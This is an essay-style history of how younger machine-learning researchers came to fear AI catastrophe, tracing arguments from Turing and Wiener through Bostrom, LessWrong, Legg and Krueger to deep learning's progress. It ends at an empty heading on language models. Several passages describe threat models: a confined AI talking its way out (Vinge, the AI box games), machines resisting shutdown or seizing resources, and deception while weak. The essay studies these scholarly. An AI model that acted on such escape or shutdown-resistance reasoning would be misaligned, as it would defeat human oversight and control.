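# How younger machine-learning researchers came to worry about the risks of advanced AI

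## Earlier warnings about intelligent machines, and why the field set them aside

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which researchers build systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Since 2000, and mostly since about 2012, a growing number of students and junior researchers have come to worry that advanced AI could escape human control, with results as bad as human extinction. Alan Turing had already raised this worry on British radio in 1951, and a handful of mathematicians and engineers restated it over the next fifty years, but very few people who built AI systems for a living did anything about it.

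The younger researchers discussed here began their careers in machine learning after 2000, most of them after 2012, when deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) began to displace older methods. The boundary is loose, since a physicist who moved into machine learning at forty, in 2015, is new to the field without being young. Studies of researchers' opinions also use different measures, with some recording age, others career stage, and others citation counts. These measures overlap only partly, so a difference between junior and senior researchers on one may not appear on another.

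### The basic terms

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) define it more broadly, calling a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, up to humanity as a whole. It matters whose values the system follows, because one that serves its owner may still harm everyone else.

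An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Several early warnings concern the second possibility, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term as the title of a widely read book. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast. A person can fear misaligned machines without expecting an intelligence explosion, and the most careful early warnings did not depend on one.

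### Machines that learn, and the purposes people give them

Turing, who had worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. He imagined machines that learn from experience, and expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs. Once the method started to work, he thought, the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he proposed nothing to prevent it.

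Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how a machine could become unpredictable to its maker. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) started from an existing IBM checkers program. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and pick the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its earlier games and look for the weights that best separate wins from losses. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it, and he could not foresee how it would play even though he knew exactly how it learned.

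Wiener rejected the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, and that they can therefore always step in and correct it. He saw two ways for correction to fail. The machine may finish before people understand what it is doing, even if they could understand it given time. Or its operators may have an off switch but lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared such operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no information about the body's position reaches the brain.

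The other was that a machine would take its instructions literally. A bottle factory set to maximize output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before anyone thought to stop it. Wiener's more serious example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules even if the country did not survive. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a process once it has begun, they need to make certain beforehand that the machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just an imitation of it. This is now called the alignment problem. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, cites a 2016 article in which Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited Wiener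 with stating the problem clearly and added that it remained unsolved.

Norbert Wiener's remedies were modest: human understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance, and scientists should keep asking whether their work still served human ends, without assuming that faster was better. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was "intellectual laziness", the failure to work out what one can and cannot leave to a machine. He had no method for checking the purpose given to a machine before switching it on, and researchers took this up as a technical problem only much later.

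Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener within months, also in the journal *Science*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. This was a fair description of the machines of 1960, but it didn't answer Wiener's argument. Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will, simply by carrying out its instructions exactly. He was afraid of the subsidiary intentions that follow strictly from a badly chosen goal.

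Samuel did not change his mind. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long report for *Fortune* magazine, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's guess that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's papers for the mathematician P. R. Masani, wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. By then Samuel, a founder of machine learning, had known the central argument for two decades and had rejected it after thinking about it.

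### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. He had it by 1959, as Muehlhauser notes, and gave it its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
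2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is thus the last invention people need to make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

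Anyone who accepts the definition will find the second and third steps hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the first and fourth. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but this was a guess. The fourth step assumes that each gain in design skill leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going, and that nothing else, such as slow experiments or scarce hardware, limits its speed. Good offered no way to measure either.

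Good also wanted the work to go ahead. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good then sketched how one might do it with vast artificial neural circuitry. He included control in the argument as a proviso.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences. He argued that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits can use people. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gave the name "singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after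 2030.

The date rested mainly on the steady growth of computing power. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the human brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be as wide as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge accepted that the singularity might then never happen. Unusually for this literature, he specified what would count as evidence against his prediction, which was hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts.

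Vinge feared extinction, and possibly worse, since the new minds might treat people as people now treat animals. He did not think anyone could prevent such minds from being built. Each advance brought such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He thought confinement would fail too, because a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly could, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with helpful advice that happened to set the prisoner free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and competition would favour less restricted models. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, and he suggested "intelligence amplification", research that strengthens people working with computers, for example by entering mixed teams in chess tournaments or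 by designing decision-support systems that take guidance from the user as well as giving it.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

The field could not dismiss Bill Joy as an outsider, because he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which he had co-founded. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and welcomed it.

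Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules) because, he argued, all three could produce things that replicate themselves. One robot or engineered organism can become many, whereas a bomb goes off once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but small groups might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Like Vinge, he based his case for intelligent machines on advances in hardware, writing that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also took seriously a scenario in which people lose control without machines seizing it. They hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. The scenario came from the manifesto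 of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had badly injured a friend of Joy's with a bomb. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but found some merit in his reasoning.

He proposed "relinquishment," meaning that societies should give up certain kinds of research. His precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, later reinforced by two international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that verification would be much harder for technologies with large commercial markets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle where necessary.

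Joy was puzzled by how calmly his colleagues took all this. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Others replied that the worries were old and that experts had already written about them. Joy's own career suggests a simpler reason for their calm, since he wrote that in decades of designing software and microprocessors he had never felt that he was working on an intelligent machine.

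### Why AI researchers did little

AI researchers had a history of overpromising. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important new mathematical theorem. When Burck spoke to him with three years to go, Simon stood by the forecast. Marvin Minsky, another founder, told the magazine that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might be ten years off, or five if people worked hard. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

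Funders lost patience well before that. In 1966 an expert committee advising the American government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and it lost most of its funding. The mathematician James Lighthill's critical report of 1973 led to deep cuts in Britain, and the American military's research agency reduced its AI grants around the same time. Investment returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and fell again at the end of the decade when these systems disappointed their buyers. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. People who had lived through one had good reason to make modest claims and to be uncomfortable when anyone spoke of superhuman machines, whether as a hope or as a threat. Few of them gave this as their motive, so this is partly an inference, but it fits the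 cautious tone of their writing.

The systems themselves gave little cause for alarm. In 1964 the best chess programs played no better than an advanced novice. Four decades later the basic problem was perception. In his lecture slides *Intelligence Explosion*, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalls that researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the machine with sight and hearing, but for more than fifty years nothing did. His example is Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford that in 2005 "drove around 'blind'". A researcher who spent the day trying to get a robot to recognise a cup would have found it hard to connect warnings of machines taking over the world with anything in the laboratory.

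The warnings were also associated with fiction and speculation. Wiener had illustrated his case with the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the bottle, Vinge wrote novels, and Joy referred to *Star Trek*. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to human survival, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Burden and colleagues find such scepticism reasonable for its time, because the ideas still lacked a formal framework and observations to support them.

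AI researchers also found little to work on in these warnings. Turing offered no remedy, and Good wanted the machine built. Vinge thought nobody could stop it, while Joy asked scientists to abandon the research. Wiener's demand that people check the purpose they give a machine could have become a research topic, but programs in the following decades were so limited that a badly chosen goal usually produced only a bad program.

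### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did eventually examine the issue formally. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Selman. AAAI's page on the study names 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanley; Thomas Dietterich; Barbara Grosz; Oren Etzioni; and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Most had been in research since well before 2000. Andrew Ng, who had finished his doctorate in the early 2000s, was one of the exceptions.

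The panel's brief covered the possible loss of human control over intelligent machines and cited Good and Vinge. After months of discussion by email and telephone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, but the panel's chairs drew only a limited comparison between the two meetings. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, at a time of rapid advances. By contrast, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

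The members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and any large-scale loss of control. One group proposed outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, and wanted to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges. Horvitz and Selman listed several, including privacy, malicious software that learns, and legal liability for the decisions of autonomous systems. Members did agree that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could do technical work on how likely one was. The interim report contains no estimate of that likelihood and no detailed rebuttal of Good's argument, so its scepticism rests on the judgement of experts who knew how poorly their systems worked.

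Not all of the panel's members shared this skepticism. David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, told an acquaintance that the singularity would certainly arrive and could do so within a couple of decades, according to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. The post also mentions a front-page *New York Times* story about the panel, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was close to the opposite of what most members thought.

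Selman later said the general view at Asilomar was that the matter deserved careful study but not urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about five years after Asilomar, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear.

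## The websites, institutes and books that reached students before 2015

When the AAAI panel met in 2009, people outside university AI departments had been arguing about superintelligence for well over a decade. Few of them built AI systems. They were programmers, philosophers, economists and readers of science fiction, and they wrote mostly on the internet, where a student of any subject could come across their work. Some of those students later went into machine learning and introduced the argument there.

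### Mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The discussion began among transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of body and mind. In the 1990s many of them met on the Extropians mailing list, which grew up around the magazine *Extropy*. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, wrote for the magazine in 1994 about a future in which engineers copy human minds into computers before anyone designs an AI. Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, all posted to the list, and each later started an institute or website that reached far more people.

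Most transhumanists looked forward to superintelligence, and at first Yudkowsky wanted to build it. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "friendly" Yudkowsky meant a machine whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. Burden and colleagues quote the scenario he thought most likely, in which the first AI able to rewrite itself gains nearly absolute physical power over the world and everything then depends on how it uses that power.

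Yudkowsky's early design gave the machine the overriding goal of becoming friendlier and let it refine its idea of friendliness from experience. In 2004 he proposed another standard, "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agree. He offered this as a design philosophy, not a blueprint, and Burden and colleagues point out that he left open how much agreement would be enough.

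Yudkowsky also informally tested Vinge's claim that people could not keep a superior mind confined. In the "AI box" experiments, he played an AI locked in a computer, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and the two talked by text. The gatekeeper could win simply by refusing to open the box. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists three games between 2002 and 2005, and in each the gatekeeper let the AI out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret and later wrote that he had lost two further games. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about machines, but they made a memorable story that people retold for years.

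The institute gradually gave up its plan to build an AI and turned to the dangers of AI. It changed its official mission in 2007, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when its aims shifted. Its main early funders included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2013 it sold the "Singularity" name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

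### Oxford, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, where philosophers and other scholars studied threats to human survival, including AI. A student who would have dismissed a private institute with "Singularity" in its name might take a paper from Oxford more seriously.

The blogs had more readers. Hanson, who was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute, started *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first material on LessWrong, a website where anyone could post, comment and vote. Most of his essays dealt with probability, common errors of reasoning and how to change one's mind. Many readers came for these and then came across the argument about AI. They also learned to express their beliefs as probabilities, which probably made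 it easier to take a small chance of an enormous disaster seriously.

Students found competing views in these sources. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length over how an intelligence explosion would go, an exchange that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that one system might improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind within days or weeks. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and spread among them, as they do in the rest of the economy, so that no single machine would get far ahead. The dispute matters because people are in much less danger if they have years to notice a badly chosen goal, and other machines to help them, than if they have only days.

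Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, took shape around 2010, with Oxford as one of its centres. Its early members mostly compared charities that work on global poverty. The same method led some of them to AI, because they reckoned that even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction would save a vast number of lives. In 2011, members of the movement founded 80,000 Hours, which advised students on careers and so could raise the risks of AI with them as they were choosing a field. Ties between the movement and the people worried about AI grew stronger in 2013, and large grants followed some years later.

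### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In 2014 Bostrom put the arguments of the previous fifteen years into one book, *Superintelligence*. Its central argument combines two ideas he had already published in papers.

Bostrom called the first the orthogonality thesis: an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple mind cannot hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis contradicts the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that a foolish or cruel goal is not worth having. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent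 agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as mathematical objects and as physically possible machines.

The other idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that certain things will usually help an agent achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had listed several in 2008: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, improving one's own abilities and acquiring resources. An agent can pursue these without anyone programming it to. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. It also has a reason to turn everything within reach into paperclip factories, including the material that people need to live.

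Giving a machine a modest goal does not obviously solve the problem. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to count again and to build more counting equipment. An off switch has similar problems. Burden and colleagues summarise work by Nate Soares and others on how much value a machine should place on someone pressing the switch. If it places too little value on this, it resists, and if it places too much, it tries to make people press the switch. If its designers balance the two exactly, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things go less than well.

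In his bottle factory example, Wiener feared that operators would fail to intervene in time. Together the two ideas add the danger that Bostrom's machine would foresee the intervention and, if it were much more intelligent than the operators, prevent it.

The orthogonality thesis, however, is about which minds are possible, and little follows from it about which ones people are likely to build. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and they can test a system while it is still weak. Bostrom replied that nobody knew how to write down a goal that would stay safe if a superintelligence pursued it, and that a weak machine which behaves well may only be waiting until it is strong. The argument also assumes an agent that consistently maximises some quantity. Burden and colleagues note that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave like that, and leave it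 open whether a superintelligence would.

*Superintelligence* found a very large audience for a dense work of philosophy, helped by praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Hardly any computer science department taught the subject, but LessWrong ran a free online reading group that covered the book section by section, with a new discussion every Monday evening. In the notes for one session, *Superintelligence 8*, the organiser reminded participants that they had different levels of expertise and asked them to look for another thread if one seemed too basic or incomprehensible.

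### Shane Legg

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, took up the subject long before the book appeared. He studied mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns to act as well as any general agent can, given infinite computing power.

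Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mostly mathematics. Part of it turns an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. No computer can calculate the result exactly, but the formula makes "superintelligence" a mathematical concept that people can prove theorems about. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* took its working definition of intelligence from Legg.

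In the last chapter Legg asked whether such machines could exist and whether building them was a good idea. He noted that a brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 million watts. He put the brain's capacity very roughly at 10^16 operations a second, based on about 10^14 synapses and neurons that fire up to 100 times a second. The fastest computer of 2008 reached 10^15. If his estimate was a hundred times too low, he wrote, a big enough machine would take about ten more years. He did not know which method would work. His list of techniques that might "suddenly advance" included neural networks and several others that never did.

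Legg argued that it was prudent to prepare for intelligent machines if their effects would be profound and there was even a small chance of their arriving in the foreseeable future. He thought that waiting until they seemed likely would leave too little time, because societies work out moral questions slowly. For example, people had debated racial and gender equality for centuries. He also thought a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might bring great prosperity as well as avert disaster.

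The thesis also shows where a doctoral student in 2008 could find others interested in the subject. Legg wrote that academics generally avoided it, and he called the Singularity Institute perhaps the "premier organisation" working on it. He cited the speakers at the institute's 2007 conference, including Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, and Peter Norvig of Google, as a sign that people were starting to take the subject seriously. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had not yet published in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

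After his doctorate, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch and moved to University College London. Lecture List includes a two-hour public talk by him at Birkbeck College on 31 October 2009. An outline of one of his talks, posted on the events website Upcoming, starts with the definition of intelligence and ends with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

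In 2011 Legg answered questions for LessWrong. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Years later he told TIME that he had made the 2028 forecast more than two decades before their conversation, so his thesis did not lead him to it. He also recalled raising the subject with people to see how they reacted, since many found it "completely bonkers".

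Legg's views differed in part from the institute's. He expected human engineers, more than the machine itself, to take a human-level system well beyond human level, and he thought further gains might become much harder. He also doubted that anyone could work out how to make AI safe before knowing what it would look like. He said researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but the analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of the machine. He thought the study of these risks would stay on the fringe until researchers began to expect human-level AI in their own lifetimes, and he did not see money as the main obstacle.

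### David Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger was closer to the typical student. He had thought AI was only science fiction until he arrived at Reed College in Oregon in 2007, where an admirer of Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that it would be the most important event in human history. Reed had no computer science department, so he took whatever related courses he could find. They disappointed him, and machine learning seemed to be statistics under another name. In the summer of 2009, he heard a five-minute introduction to deep learning during a neuroscience programme in Houston. He liked the idea until the lecturer ended with the common view that such networks did not work.

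Late in 2012, Krueger was giving up on a career in music and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects when he started watching a free online course on neural networks. It was taught by Geoffrey Hinton, whose group in Toronto had just won the main image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Krueger was even more struck by a network that wrote text one letter at a time. The text rambled, but it contained plausible new words. He had assumed that human-level AI was probably a century away, and now thought it might be a couple of decades away. By his account, he decided in one afternoon that he had to join a deep-learning group.

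By then he was worried about where AI might lead, though not for Bostrom's reasons. He thought competition drove people to do things nobody wanted, and that it might lead them to replace themselves with machines bit by bit. He knew people in "obscure corners of the internet" had similar fears, and he found their arguments pretty good. He was never quite convinced that a superintelligent machine would necessarily want to take over, but he could see how reckless people might build one that did.

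In 2013 Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio led one of the few large deep-learning groups. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, would look forward to machines replacing humanity, or would not have thought about it. Most had not thought about it, although a few did welcome being replaced. One evening over drinks, a fellow student asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

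*Superintelligence* made the subject harder to avoid. Journalists asked AI researchers about it, and many were annoyed. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, then sent his group's mailing list the broadcast and an article critical of an open letter on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks, had published the letter in January 2015 with a list of research priorities.

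Krueger answered that he agreed more with the "alarmists", though not entirely. He thought the list of priorities understated the urgency, perhaps deliberately, to win wider support. He quoted its warning that a system trying to complete a task has a natural reason to avoid being switched off, and pointed out that designing a workable off switch was still an open problem. He wanted researchers to refocus radically on such questions. He thought political change mattered even more, because countries and companies would gain from powerful AI long before its risks affected them. The thread had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio objecting, in a conversation around the same time, that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Bengio later came to share much of Krueger's worry.

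Krueger believes he was the second person to go into AI largely out of concern about human extinction, after Owain Evans, who did so a couple of years earlier. He may have missed someone, but he argued about the subject for years as a student in Montreal, so if there had been many others, he would probably have heard of them.

Krueger's account of these years is a recollection, and he has argued for his side since then. He thinks the objections he heard were poor, and Bengio might describe the same thread differently. The email is better evidence than the conversation over drinks because its wording dates from the time. Legg's thesis and his 2011 answers also date from the time, but people still look them up because of what he did afterwards. A student who read LessWrong in 2010 and found the argument weak, or who worried for a year and then stopped, had little reason to write about it. The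 two stories show how the idea could reach a future researcher, but not what share of readers it convinced. They also suggest that the websites and the book did not create the worry from nothing, since Legg had made his forecast years before LessWrong existed and Krueger had reached a version of the fear through his views on competition.

### What researchers told LessWrong at the time

In his email Krueger recommended a collection of interviews in which AI researchers gave their opinions on the danger. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member known as XiXiDu, had conducted them by email from 2011 to 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his standard letter, in which he told the experts that he was not a journalist and was writing for a community blog. Kruel had no fixed method for choosing people and found them through Wikipedia, web searches and readers' suggestions.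 He asked when they expected human-level AI, and how likely it was that people would die out if someone built it badly.

| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI | Chance of extinction from badly built AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2028 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", soon after human-level AI |
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2050 | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | 2052 | Under 1% |
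| Michael Littman, Rutgers | 2062 | Practically zero |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | In 100 years | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes, a long-established AI researcher | Rejected the question | Zero |

People could expect powerful AI fairly soon without fearing it. Nilsson, one of the field's founders, gave a 90% chance that a machine able to do most human jobs would become vastly superhuman within five years, but he put the chance of human extinction at one in ten thousand. He still wanted a little more safety work right away, and much more as the technology came closer.

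Some of the others had specific objections. Littman did not believe that a machine could make itself much more intelligent by thinking about its own design, because intelligence depends on trying things out in the world, which takes time. This directly challenges Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Hayes saw no reason to expect a machine to have feelings towards people, and imagined a superintelligence as an unworldly scholar who answers questions and wants nothing else. LessWrong readers replied that hostility was irrelevant, since a machine that cared only about answering questions would still have a use for more computers. Hayes and his critics were not addressing each other's arguments. Omohundro's paper might have helped, but few AI researchers knew of it.

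Irritation was also common. Littman reported that after every demonstration of a learning robot, somebody asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He said the question ended all useful discussion, and he thought the public was already hypersensitive. His opinion had not softened after *Superintelligence* came out. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, quotes him calling predictions of computers suddenly turning on people "simply not realistic".

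In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), Kruel reported that most of the experts had not yet replied and that some who had would not let him publish their answers. Schmidhuber, a neural-network pioneer at the institute where Legg had done his doctorate, told him that some AI researchers were interested in the risks but that most "don't think it's relevant right now". Schmidhuber was not trying to recruit anybody, and his account fits what Krueger found in Montreal two years later. He thought it hopeless to ensure that every AI would be friendly, because once someone published a working recipe, many people would give their machines many different goals.

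In the comments underneath, Carl Shulman, who had been the gatekeeper in the 2005 AI box game, warned Kruel that unsolicited emails from a layman might put researchers off the subject before they saw a proper treatment of it, and mentioned that Bostrom was writing a book. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who both became machine-learning researchers, also commented. Another reader, Daniel Burfoot, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2150 but still made a small donation to the Singularity Institute because he thought so much was at stake. He suggested as a milestone a program that could invent pictures of Manhattan streets good enough to fool people, a goal that seemed to him ["impossibly distant"](#) in 2011.

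Of the six people in the table, only Legg and Rohrer had finished their doctorates after 2000, and their answers on extinction differed widely. Rohrer called his numbers wild guesses and thought awareness of the risk was already high. Legg had been reading Yudkowsky and Bostrom since at least 2008.

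## How deep learning's progress changed what researchers expected

Most of the researchers who answered LessWrong's questions between 2011 and 2013 thought human-level AI was decades away, and little in their own work suggested otherwise. Over the next ten years, neural networks achieved results that most people in the field had not expected so soon.

### Images, video games and Go

In the ImageNet competition, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, with five guesses from 1,000 categories. The best entry had an error rate of 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Rival teams had spent years designing detectors for edges, textures and shapes by hand, while AlexNet learned its own from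 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards meant for video games.

The method was more surprising than the score because neural networks were decades old and most researchers believed deep ones did not work. Burden and colleagues credit the success to better hardware, which finally let people make the networks large and deep. The result also helped draw Krueger, then watching Hinton's online course, into the field.

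AlexNet could label pictures but not act on them. At the end of 2013, DeepMind, the company Legg had co-founded, presented a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without being told the rules. It tried moves, largely at random at first, and gradually learned to estimate how many points each move would eventually bring. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The network beat earlier programs on six of the first seven games and an expert human on three. By 2015 a single design, with the same settings for every game, reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. This was a small version of what Legg's thesis had called intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many environments. But the system scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player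 must do many things in the right order before earning any points.

Researchers expected Go to be much harder for computers than chess. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is winning by counting pieces, which doesn't work in Go, and many researchers thought a champion-level program was at least ten years away. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. It had learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then from playing against itself. In the second game it made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. Wiener had described how Samuel could not predict the moves of his own checkers program, but AlphaGo was making unpredictable moves against the best humans alive. In 2017 a successor learned without any human games. After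 three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

### Language models and ChatGPT

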